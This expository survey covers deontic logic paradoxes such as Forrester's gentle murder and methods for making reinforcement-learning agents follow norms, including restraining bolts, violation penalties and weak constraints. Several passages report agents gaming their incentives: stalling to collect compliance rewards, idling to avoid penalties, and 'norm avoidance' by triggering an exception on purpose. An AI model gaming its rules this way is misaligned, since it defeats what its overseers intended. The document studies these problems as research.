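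The two duties can be separated by time, since the ban applies before the transfer and the duty to notify applies after it. However, José Carmo and Andrew Jones require a solution to work for timeless examples too. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot give one about a holiday cottage, where there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Both rules apply to the same fence at the same moment, so the order of events cannot separate them.

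### The gentle murder

James Forrester's example from 1984 needs only one conditional. Let k mean that John Doe kills his mother, and g that he kills her gently:

- Doe must not kill his mother: O(¬k).
- If he kills her, he must kill her gently: k → O(g).
- He kills her: k.

The last two formulas give O(g). Killing gently is a way of killing, so g entails k, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligatory statement entails is obligatory too. So O(k) follows, meaning Doe ought to kill his mother. This is absurd, and it also contradicts O(¬k).

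The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to avoid this conclusion. One can deny that O(g) follows from k and the second rule, or reject the principle that whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. Ross's paradox about posting or burning a letter depends on the same principle, which was already some reason to doubt it.

### One violation constant for three outcomes

Both puzzles also arise in Anderson's reduction because it proves every theorem of standard deontic logic. With O(p) defined as □(¬p → V), the ban on killing is □(k → V), and the duty to kill gently, once it applies, is □(¬g → V). If Doe kills gently, he kills, so V is true by the ban. If he does not kill gently, V is true by the duty to do so. A violation is therefore inevitable, which contradicts the axiom ¬□V.

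Moving the condition inside the necessity operator removes the contradiction and turns the second rule into □((k ∧ ¬g) → V). But this formula already follows from □(k → V), so it adds nothing. The constant V has only two values, so it cannot rank three outcomes.

### Full and weak compliance

An LTL formula can also only be true or false. The obvious compliance formula for Forrester's two rules is G ¬k ∧ G(k → g). It is consistent, since a duty to kill gently never follows from the fact that Doe kills. But the second part is true whenever the first is, so the formula is equivalent to G ¬k.

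In the office, too, the compliance formula for both rules becomes permanently false when the agent sends a record without authorisation. An agent trained only to make the formula true then has no reason to notify the data officer.

In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues consider two standards that a single formula could express. If the primary duty is O(p|q), its secondary duty is O(r|q ∧ ¬p), which applies exactly when someone violates the primary duty.

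- A trace is **fully compliant** if it complies with every obligation in the normative system.
- A trace is **weakly compliant** if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with a secondary duty for that obligation.

Fully compliant traces are therefore also weakly compliant, but under Alechina and colleagues' formula for the Privacy Act, a weakly compliant run must include at least one breach.

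Neufeld and colleagues prove that each standard makes one of the two duties idle, as long as no other obligation conflicts with them. Their first proposition is that **under full compliance, deleting the secondary duty changes nothing**:

1. A trace that complies with every rule also complies with the rules that remain after the deletion.
2. Conversely, suppose that a trace complies with all the remaining rules. These include the primary duty, so there is no state where q is true and p is false.
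3. The condition of the secondary duty is therefore never met, and the trace cannot violate it.

The second proposition is that under weak compliance, deleting the primary duty changes nothing. This assumes that the secondary duty has no secondary duty itself and that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force.

1. Nothing could excuse a breach of the secondary duty, so every weakly compliant trace complies with it. This is true before and after the deletion.
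2. If a trace is weakly compliant with all the rules, deleting the primary duty leaves the excuses for its other breaches in place, so it is weakly compliant with the remaining rules.
3. If a trace is weakly compliant with the remaining rules, it complies with the secondary duty. This excuses any breach of the primary duty, so the trace is weakly compliant with all the rules.

Step 2 also requires that the primary duty not be the secondary duty for some other rule, a condition the paper omits. Suppose the company also requires a written explanation from an agent that fails to give notice. An agent that leaks a record and then gives notice is weakly compliant. If the company deletes the duty to notify, nothing excuses the leak, and the same trace is no longer weakly compliant. The proposition holds for Forrester's example and the original two office rules.

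For the gentle murder, weak compliance is G(k → g), which holds on a trace where Doe gently kills someone every day. Neufeld and colleagues object that the rule about gentleness "should not give us license to murder". They accept weak compliance for the Privacy Act, where destroying the information legally compensates for collecting it. The office rules are closer to the murder case, since telling the data officer about a leak does not get the record back.

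### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested both standards in their merchant game. Some areas of the forest are dangerous because bandits attack there. The merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in this version. The merchant cannot reach the market without crossing one dangerous area. It can avoid a second one, but the route through it offers more resources. The pacifist rules are:

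- The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- If it is in one, it must negotiate.
- Unloading its goods for the bandits counts as negotiating.

Given the full set of rules, their algorithm produces a formula equivalent to G ¬danger. No route to the market satisfies this formula, so the merchant can never leave the area around its home.

For weak compliance, they removed the ban on danger and ran the algorithm again. The new formula is G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)), where "empty" means the merchant carries nothing. It requires the merchant to hand over its goods whenever it is in danger, but gives it no reason to stay out of danger. The best route under this formula goes through both dangerous areas. Read literally, the formula is also violated if the merchant arrives in danger with nothing to hand over.

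The desired behaviour is to cross the first dangerous area, hand over the goods there, and avoid the second. A supervisor that ran a theorem prover at every step produced this behaviour, but neither formula did.

### Separate penalties

The restraining bolts that Neufeld and colleagues developed later give each norm its own violation formula and its own penalty. For Forrester's example, suppose that F k carries a penalty of 100 and F(k ∧ ¬g) a penalty of 10. The total separates all three outcomes, which neither compliance formula can do:

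| Outcome | Full compliance: G ¬k | Weak compliance: G(k → g) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe does not kill | true | true | 0 |
| Doe kills gently | false | true | 100 |
| Doe kills cruelly | false | false | 110 |

Any two positive penalties would produce the same order, because Doe cannot break the second rule without also breaking the first. The sizes matter when an agent has to compare different numbers of breaches. With these penalties, one cruel killing carries a smaller total penalty than two gentle ones.

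In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues apply this method to the pacifist merchant. One violation formula covers entering a dangerous area, and the other covers being attacked there and not unloading. They computed a penalty of 2.9 for the first violation and 67.7 for the second, which breaches the secondary duty. The merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second area.

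Even with the penalties, Neufeld and colleagues had to set the game to force the merchant towards the market, since otherwise it could get stuck around its home. In another test, a merchant subject only to the ban on danger circled near its home until time ran out. Penalties rank the merchant's options correctly after it enters danger, but whether it sets out at all depends on how the penalties compare with the rewards for trading.

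The ranking also does not show that Doe now has a duty to be gentle. A different rulebook could contain two unconditional bans, one on gentle killing with a penalty of 100 and one on cruel killing with a penalty of 110. Every trace receives the same total penalty under both rulebooks, so an agent would learn the same behaviour from either. Only the original rulebook contains a duty to kill gently if one kills, so it is impossible to tell from the penalties alone which rulebook Doe is subject to.

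Trying to recover the duty by calling the least bad remaining option obligatory once Doe is certain to kill creates accidental duties, as with the reception robot's hat. If the only gentle method available to Doe involves wearing gloves, wearing them becomes a duty, although no rule mentions gloves.

### When no option complies

Doe could have obeyed both rules by not killing, but when rules conflict, no available option complies with all of them. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines a conflict between p and q as O(p) ∧ O(q) ∧ ¬◊(p ∧ q), meaning that both are obligatory but they are not possible together. In Plato's dilemma, for example, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch but must rush a choking child to hospital at the same time.

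Suppose the office agent must also send customers their own records on request (r). The compliance formulas are G(r → s) for this rule and G(¬a → ¬s) for the ban on unauthorised sending. If a customer makes a request that nobody has authorised, the agent must send the record to satisfy the first formula and must not send it to satisfy the second. The conjunction is satisfiable, because it can be true of traces without such requests, but it is false of every trace that contains one, whatever the agent does.

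If such a request is certain to arrive, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the conjunction. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a method that maximises this probability therefore cannot distinguish one policy from another. If requests are rare, the method can still compare policies by how they affect the chance of a request, but it cannot compare them once a request has arrived.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore give each norm a weight as well as an LTL formula. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides which norms to suspend. While a norm is suspended, its automaton skips the current step and stays in the same state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each penalty shrinks by a factor of 0.99 for every step into the future. The agent plans to satisfy each norm on the steps where it is not suspended, with the lowest expected total penalty,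 which usually means suspending the least important norms for the shortest possible time. As new events occur, it can revise its earlier decisions about which steps to skip.

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not interrupt people who are talking (weight 5).
- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000).

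The robot cannot satisfy even the first norm by itself, because a person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. It learns to suspend the norm briefly while it recharges, since with a flat battery it would have to suspend the norm forever. In three other situations, it compares these costs:

| Situation | Robot's choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | Wait: 2.97 | Vacuum it up: 200 |
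| Broken glass would damage the robot and may injure a person, whom it cannot warn | Vacuum it up: 200 | Leave it for even one step: at least 5,001 |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone | Interrupt, and leave the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it up: 200 |

The 5,001 is the penalty for one step with a dirty room plus a one-in-eight chance of an injury (1 + 0.125 × 40,000). In the last situation, the possible interruption accounts for only 3.96. The other 100 is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …).

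This last choice depends heavily on the discount. If penalties shrank by a factor of 0.995 instead, the penalty for a room that stayed dirty forever would be 200 and the total would be about 204, so the robot would damage itself by vacuuming up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. It is hard to see why the robot's duty to protect itself should depend on such a small change in the discount.

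Their paper does not discuss contrary-to-duty obligations, as Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2024, but the method ranks Forrester's three outcomes correctly. For example, the ban on killing could have a weight of 100 and the rule about gentleness a weight of 10. Doe then suspends only the ban for one step if he kills gently, but both norms if he kills cruelly.

Duties that last longer are easier to evade. After an unauthorised transfer, the office agent must keep a log for the rest of the day. If it suspends the log rule for the step in which it makes the transfer, the rule's automaton never registers the transfer. The agent then incurs one penalty and can go without a log all day, whereas the restraining bolts would count a violation at every step without a log.

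The method also needs a complete model of the environment, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Scheutz and Little later described this line of work as feasible only in small domains.

### Weak constraints

Answer set programming takes a similar approach to conflicts but can also express which duties apply. A programmer writes rules, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain only what the rules support. A hard constraint eliminates any answer set that breaks it. Breaking a weak constraint only adds a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight at the highest level, then uses the lower levels to break ties.

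*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes norms in this way. For each action, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints require the agent to do whatever is obligatory and avoid whatever is forbidden. Each norm is a weak constraint that penalises answer sets without the corresponding obligation.

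In one version of Plato's dilemma, an answer set is penalized at level 3 if it lacks a duty to help the child in an emergency, and at level 2 if it lacks a duty to meet the friend. A hard constraint rules out doing both. Level 3 penalties are minimized first, so the only optimal answer set contains the duty to help the child.

For a contrary-to-duty obligation, the weak constraint penalises answer sets in which the agent breaks the primary duty but the secondary duty is missing. If we encode Forrester's example this way and add the fact that Doe kills, the solver derives that he is obliged to kill gently, an obligation that penalties alone cannot express. However, the primary duty not to kill then disappears from the answer set, because a hard constraint excludes any answer set in which the agent does something forbidden. The breach appears only as a penalty. Carmo and Jones's requirements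 for a solution, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include being able to represent that a violation has occurred.

Hatschka and colleagues also use the cottage to show why a contrary-to-duty obligation is not an exception. A third rule, that a cottage by the sea may have a fence, is a real exception, so a fence there breaks no rule and can be any colour. Away from the sea, a white fence is better than a red one but still breaks the ban. The rule "There may be a fence if it is white" would not count that white fence as a violation, and neither does a formula for weak compliance. The designer has to write the seaside exception into both violation formulas, as F(fence ∧ ¬sea) and F(fence ∧ ¬sea ∧ ¬white).

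If two norms are at different levels, no number of breaches of the lower one can outweigh a single breach of the higher one. If they are at the same level, the weights of the breaches add up, so breaching three norms with a weight of 1 each is as bad as breaching one norm with a weight of 3. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot has only weights, so enough steps with a dirty room would justify the robot damaging itself if discounting did not limit the total.

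Hatschka and colleagues tested their program as a filter on the moves of a trained Pac-Man agent and compared it with the theorem-proving supervisor. When the rules forbade eating the blue ghost but allowed the orange one, Pac-Man ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game with the program and 0.01 with the supervisor. It won 90.6% of its games with the program and 94.0% with the supervisor. They think the difference in wins probably arose because their program lets Pac-Man lose a game rather than eat a forbidden ghost.

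A strict ranking of norms can cause much bigger problems if every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues warned in 2026 that an agent may then ignore its lower-priority norms and its task entirely, because pursuing them would slightly raise the chance of violating the top-ranked norm.

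## Training agents with penalties for violations

Separate penalties rank the outcomes of the gentle murder correctly, but someone has to choose their sizes and an agent has to learn from them. Neufeld and colleagues use restraining bolts for this, a technique other researchers had designed to reward agents for making formulas true.

### The original restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a "restraining bolt" that a designer can add to a learning agent. The name comes from the Star Wars films, where owners attach restraining bolts to droids to limit what they can do. The agent's bolt consists of a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward, and a labelling function. The agent receives the bolt's rewards in addition to those for its own task.

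One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It earns a reward for every delivery, but it can't recognise people or remember whom it has served. The bolt requires it to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. A policy that depends only on the robot's own state cannot follow this rule, because that state doesn't record who has received what.

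The automata for the formulas supply the missing memory:

1. A program translates each formula into an automaton.
2. Each state of a new, combined environment consists of one environment state, s, and one state of each automaton, q₁ to qₘ.
3. After each action a, the environment moves to a new state, s′, and each automaton reads the new labels and moves to its next state.
4. The agent receives its usual reward, R(s, a, s′), plus the reward rᵢ for every automaton that is now in a final state.

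In the combined environment, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so ordinary learning algorithms work unmodified. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the combined environment is also optimal for the original problem, in which rewards depend on the whole trace. The drawback is that each automaton multiplies the number of states, so three automata with three states each multiply it by 27.

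The robot can access the states of the automata but not the labels, so the bolt can use a sensor that the robot lacks, such as a camera with software that estimates guests' ages. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of training. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the formulas, since a bolt may require something the agent cannot do. They also do not specify how large the rewards should be.

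### Why rewarding compliance backfires

The party rule describes a task that the robot can finish, and in these experiments an episode ends once the agent has satisfied the formula. A compliance formula such as G(q → p) is true from the first step until somebody breaks the norm. Its automaton is in a final state at each of those steps, so the agent keeps collecting the reward, even while q is false and the norm requires nothing. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. The car would earn the reward whenever there are no pedestrians, so it might learn to prolong its journey instead of reaching its destination.

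In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues calculated the effect for a small version of their merchant game. The merchant receives 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. Points lose a tenth of their value with every step of delay, which is a discount factor γ of 0.9. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, and there is a rock and a tree on the way to the market. A compliance formula forbids taking wood from the tree, with a reward r for every step at which the merchant complies. They compare three policies:

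- **Obey:** the merchant fights its way out of danger, extracts ore, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore.
- **Take the wood:** it also extracts wood, which forfeits r for one step, and sells both resources.
- **Stall:** it stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying in vain to escape. After 15 attempts its injuries reach the maximum and it loses 50 points.

The value of obeying, for example, is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹). With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

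| Policy | Points from the game | Rewards for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.37 | 6.513r |
| Take the wood | 143.04 | 5.857r |
| Stall | −10.29 | 7.941r |

Obeying is better than taking the wood only if 0.656r is more than 67.67, so r must be above 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling only if 1.428r is less than 85.66, so r must be below 59.99. No reward meets both conditions. The merchant takes the wood when the reward is small and stalls when it is large.

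A discount factor of 0.8 would allow a reward between about 76 and 123. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task.

The calculation also assumes that the automaton returns to a final state after a breach, because it deducts r for only one step. In the original bolt the automaton would not return, because a G formula stays false once a trace has violated it. The merchant would then lose r for the step of the breach and for the five steps after it. This lowers the first bound from 103.14 to 22.01, so any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 would work. However, after cutting down one tree, the merchant would have no reason to spare the next, because it would have no more rewards for compliance to lose.

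Giving the reward only once, at the end of a run without violations, has the same defect. It does remove the incentive to stall, since stalling only delays the reward. The original bolt can give the reward this way by using an atomic statement, Done, which is true when the episode is over.

### Penalties instead of rewards

The same 2024 paper introduces normative restraining bolts, which attach a negative reward to each violation formula. Neufeld and colleagues credit the idea to Anderson's reduction. In their version, the sanction is the negative reward, which the agent receives each time an automaton detects a violation. The automaton then resets.

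With a penalty of r in the small game, the totals become 75.37 for obeying, 143.04 − 0.656r for taking the wood, and −10.29 for stalling. Any penalty above 103.14 makes obeying the best policy. The penalty has no upper limit because the merchant no longer earns anything by stalling.

Neufeld and colleagues then tested three sets of rules in the full merchant game, with penalties they chose by trial and error. Without rules, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights in the dangerous areas.

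| Rules | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist: stay out of dangerous areas, and unload your goods if attacked in one | 5 for entering, 120 for not unloading | Unloads in the area it has to cross and avoids the other |
| Environmentally friendly: take no wood, unless you are carrying none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 when the exception applies | Takes wood exactly once |
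| Early: reach the market before sunset | 50 | Takes a shorter and less profitable route |

These routes are good evidence that suitable penalties exist for each set of rules on this map. The third case also shows that the method can handle a duty with a deadline, which the algorithm for deriving compliance formulas from defeasible rules could not. But trial and error becomes harder as norms interact.

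Penalties can also make agents passive if doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, trained agents to complete two goals in a simulated café with an arbitrary local rule, such as a one-way system. Each goal earned 10 points, each breach cost 20 and each collision cost 5. These are results for the simpler of their two neural networks, on the café layout it had trained on:

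| | Goals achieved | Both goals achieved without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100% | 6.7% |
| Penalties for breaches and collisions | 10.7% | 8.0% |

With penalties, the agents waited on 55% of their steps, and in 19% of the test episodes they did nothing but wait. With an extra reward for moving towards the goal, these figures were 39% and 8.7%. The experiment did not test restraining bolts, because the agents had to learn the rule from the sanctions and had no automaton to track it. Li and colleagues also removed both penalties together, so the collision penalty may explain part of the waiting. Still, the stalling calculation covers only the incentive that rewards create, and agents can have other reasons to stall.

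### Computing penalties from a ranking

A designer often knows which norm matters more, but not how many points to deduct for a breach. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

The method treats each norm as a separate objective. For each norm, the agent learns a function that estimates how many violations will follow if it takes a given action in a given state, with later violations weighing less. Another function estimates future task rewards. The agent multiplies each violation estimate by that norm's penalty, subtracts the results from the estimated task rewards, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose sending a record would earn the office agent 12 points and cause one violation, while waiting would earn 5 points and cause none. The agent sends the record if the penalty is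 below 7.

The ranking is strict, or lexicographic. As with the levels of weak constraints, a lower norm only breaks ties between policies that do equally well on the norms above it, and the task comes last. Neufeld and colleagues call the result a prioritised compliance policy and find penalties for it in three steps:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration computes every policy that is optimal for some choice of positive penalties.
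2. The program selects the policy from this set that fits the ranking.
3. A linear program finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which this policy beats every other policy in the set.

In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, one of which it had to cross. The computed penalties were 15.5 for arriving after sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

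The more important norm thus has the smaller penalty, probably because trading already gives the merchant a strong incentive to reach the market, so a small penalty is enough. Computed penalties measure how large a penalty is needed to keep an agent compliant in a particular environment, not how serious a breach is. For the pacifist rules, the computed penalties are a little over half the size of the hand-chosen ones.

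### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove two pairs of results. The first pair concerns norms that don't conflict:

- If in every state there is some action that is optimal for every norm at once, then there is a policy that is optimal for all the norms.
- Any such policy minimises the discounted violations of each norm, as mentioned earlier.

The second pair allows conflicts but requires a complete ranking of the norms:

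- A prioritised compliance policy always exists.
- Every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

All of this concerns optimal policies, so it applies to a trained agent only if the agent has finished learning. It also assumes the labels are correct, because an automaton cannot detect a violation that the labels leave out.

Discounting also affects which violations the agent chooses. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for 0.96 of a violation today, so an agent that fits the theorem exactly would choose two later violations over one immediate violation of the same norm. A company that wants the fewest leaked records may not want an agent that makes this choice.

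Convex hull value iteration also takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies in the set is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so five actions and twenty states could give 95 trillion policies. For the merchant with two conflicting norms, the computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities, so somebody must have a model of the environment even though the agent later learns without one.

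### Changing the norms after training

Because each norm has its own function, a designer can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero, and switch it back on later. The other penalties may need adjusting, which requires solving the linear program again, but the designer doesn't have to repeat the computationally intensive first step or the training.

To test this, Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from taking wood but added a permission, in force only after 15 steps, to take wood if it had none. The penalty for breaking the ban was 88.1, and the permission cancelled it. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

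The theorems do not cover an agent whose norms change in this way. The agent can adapt without retraining, but it may need retraining to adapt well, because its estimates are based on continuing with the policy it learned under the old norms. If a merchant has learned to leave all trees alone and the designer then lifts the ban, the merchant will probably cut down a tree next to it, because it gets points for that immediately. But it may not make a detour to reach a tree, because its estimates for the detour are still based on leaving the tree alone when it gets there.

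### Pac-Man and neural networks

The merchant's map is small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks and moved to Pac-Man, where computing every optimal policy is infeasible. Their maze measures 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while. Pac-Man gains 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost catches it.

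They used two standard learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of each action. In both cases, the network's input includes the current state of every automaton. The norms were:

- **Vegan:** do not eat ghosts.
- **Permission:** eating the blue ghost is allowed.
- **Hungry:** eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
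- **Penalty:** after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

To choose the penalties, a search program tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, with values from 50 to 5,000. For each combination, the researchers trained five agents and had each play 1,000 games. They rated the results by adding the average game score, as a share of the maximum, to the share of possible violations avoided for each norm, multiplied by b for a lower-ranked norm and by b² for a higher-ranked one. With b = 10, perfect compliance with the higher norm adds 100 to the rating, perfect compliance with the lower norm adds 10, and a perfect game score adds 1.

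The search replaces an infeasible computation with a feasible one that still takes a lot of processor time. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains each agent for that long takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

After the search, they trained 20 new agents for each set of norms and tested each one on 10,000 games. The table gives the results for the algorithm they had used in the search, with DQN as the baseline:

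| Norms | Algorithm | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan, with permission | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | hungry 0.033, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

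Hungry and vegan conflict, and hungry has priority. Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost early and then no more, which would give no hungry violations and one vegan violation per game. The PPO agents came close to this, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. The agents in the last row also nearly always stopped for a turn after eating a ghost, as their contrary-to-duty obligation required.

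The choice of algorithm made a large difference. DQN agents with the same two conflicting norms won only 18% of their games and missed the hungry deadline in 41%. The penalties also mattered. When the permission to eat the blue ghost was added to these norms, DQN agents averaged 0.17 hungry violations and 0.21 violations of the remaining ban per game. A different set of penalties reduced these figures to 0.08 and 0.05.

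Agents that learned from images of the game instead of a list of its features also did well on the simplest norm, vegan, with 0.0009 violations per game. But training failed when the hungry and vegan norms applied together. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the penalty for missing the hungry deadline comes long after the decisions that caused it, so the agent has difficulty connecting the penalty to those decisions.

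Two earlier methods, which plan with answer set programming, averaged 0.06 and 0.19 vegan violations per game. Both need an abstract model of the game, whereas the restraining bolt needs only the violation formulas and labels. The restraining bolt's rate of fewer than one violation in 100 games is a strong result for a method that deters violations with point penalties, but it does not guarantee compliance.

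### When a penalty becomes a price

An agent that maximises its total points will break a norm whenever doing so gains it more points than the penalty takes away. In the small merchant game, a penalty of 110 is enough to protect the tree while the market pays 100 points per resource. If the market starts paying 120, the penalty needed rises to 113.77, and a merchant trained at the new price under the same ban and the same penalty of 110 will cut down the tree.

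The objection to a finite penalty is that an agent may break the norm whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. The agent weighs a penalty like any other loss. Pac-Man loses 500 points when a ghost catches it, though this violates no norm, and a 500-point penalty for eating a ghost would have the same weight. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that if the rewards for a task have no upper bound, a violation may be worthwhile however large the penalty. The dissertation also considers reducing the agent's reward to zero after a violation, but this would improve a negative reward, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

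In a fixed environment with known rewards, computed penalties are high enough that an agent never gains by violating a norm. They also allow for delay and uncertainty, which are easy to overlook when setting penalties by hand. If a deadline is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 100 for missing it counts as only about 12 when the agent decides. A 1% risk of a violation counts as a hundredth of the penalty. But if the rewards change, the old penalties may be too low.

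If the agent directly applies a strict ranking of compliance above its task, violations need no penalty values. The agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then considers its task only to choose among them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, had already given compliance its own reward function, separate from the task's, so that punishments of any size work.

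The Pinocchio dissertation illustrates strict priority with an autonomous taxi that wants to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h to a nearby parking space, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a million points. If stopping on the road were penalized instead, the taxi would still stop there if the penalty were less than 40.

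Ranking norms in strict priority can make an agent neglect its task and its lower-ranked norms, as Neufeld and colleagues warned in 2026. Their example is a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. If there is no risk in the garage and a tiny risk on the road, the car never leaves the garage. Computed penalties don't solve this problem, because they are designed to reproduce the strict ranking.

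With a finite penalty, the car can leave the garage. Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and has a one in 100,000 chance of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 500,000 points, the expected loss is 5 points, so the car makes the trip. It would still not cause a certain collision for any gain below 500,000 points. Weighing small risks against gains is therefore reasonable, and any agent that acts in an uncertain world needs some way to do it. But the same calculation also weighs deliberate breaches against gains. A policy of causing a collision on purpose once in 100,000 trips carries the same expected penalty as an equal risk of an accident, although few legal systems would treat the two alike.

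The Pac-Man experiments provide some evidence that agents comply less with lesser norms when the rating is closer to a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues varied b, which determines this closeness, for agents with the hungry norm and a ban on eating any ghost except the blue one. As b increased, compliance with hungry improved slightly, while compliance with the ban became much worse. The agents did not abandon their task, and their scores rose because eating forbidden ghosts earns points. The claim that an agent may give up its task therefore rests on the argument about the car.

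The Pinocchio dissertation proposes a compromise between penalties and giving strict priority to avoiding violations. The agent keeps every action whose expected violations are within a fixed margin of the minimum, then chooses the one with the highest reward. Suppose three actions have 0, 1 and 0.2 expected violations, and rewards of 10, 20 and 15. Strict priority selects the first, while a margin of 0.3 selects the third. The margin also prevents small errors in the agent's estimates from ruling out an action practically as good as the best one.

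The agent accepts extra risk within the margin for any gain in reward, however small, but does not exceed the margin for any reward. The designer still has to choose the margin, and the agent applies it separately at each step, so the extra risk can accumulate. Ten decisions that each add 0.2 expected violations add two expected violations in total, even though each decision is within the margin.

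## What explicit obligation operators still provide

A trained agent can avoid violations even if nothing in its software represents an obligation. Pac-Man's network receives the states of the automata and outputs a move, which is enough to avoid ghosts. The case for keeping an obligation operator depends on what information people and other programs may need about such an agent.

### Questions for the office agent

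Suppose the office agent has its violation formulas and their automata but no rulebook, and has just sent a record without authorisation. The verdict on the notice rule has not changed, but the rule's automaton is now in the state "notice due". If somebody has named the states, the agent can tell from this one what it must do now.

Without named states, the agent could infer its duties from the acts that all violation-free continuations share, but this brings back accidental duties. If the mail server is down and only the telephone works, every such continuation includes a telephone call, although the rule requires only a notice.

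Deriving one norm from another is harder. If anyone who may send a customer's record may also send the customer's address, an authorisation to send the record also covers the address. But, as with section 3 of the Privacy Act, the violation formulas contain no permission from which the agent could infer this.

Some norms also give people the power to create or end duties. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give the example of a buyer who has been offered a telephone. By accepting, the buyer takes on a duty to pay and gives the seller a duty to hand over the telephone. Their logic is a STIT logic, whose central operator means "the agent sees to it that". It can express that the buyer can act now so that both duties hold at the next moment. As they note, Lorini had expressed obligations over time in such a logic with violation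 atoms, so an obligation operator is not needed here. But STIT logics can refer to what an agent could do, which LTL cannot.

On a day without violations, all the compliance formulas are true, whether or not any rule applied. Another formula and an extra atom are enough to show whether a rule applied, but an auditor may also want to know why one did not. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a ban on stopping on the road has an exception for taxis, but only while they are in service. A taxi that switches to "in service" just to stop legally never makes the violation formula true. The dissertation calls this "norm avoidance". An auditor could detect it from a log of who triggered each exception, but the log's designer has to know which statements are exceptions, and a single combined formula does not mark them.

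Finally, the agent may have to explain why it refused to forward a record. It can report which violation formula the act would have made true, and use a table that links formulas to clauses to cite the relevant clause. This works if each formula comes from one clause. But the formula G((m ∨ v) → a), which an algorithm derived from a ban, an exception and several definitions, does not show which of them mattered.

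The Pinocchio dissertation keeps these parts separate. A program called the judge builds a graph of arguments for each norm. For the ban on stopping, one argument is the taxi company's exception. The police have one reply that there is a free parking space nearby and another that the road is a high-speed one. Anyone can follow the graph to see why the judge counted a stop as a violation. However, the graph explains only the judge's verdict. The learning agent receives a number, and its reasons for stopping may be unrelated to the arguments.

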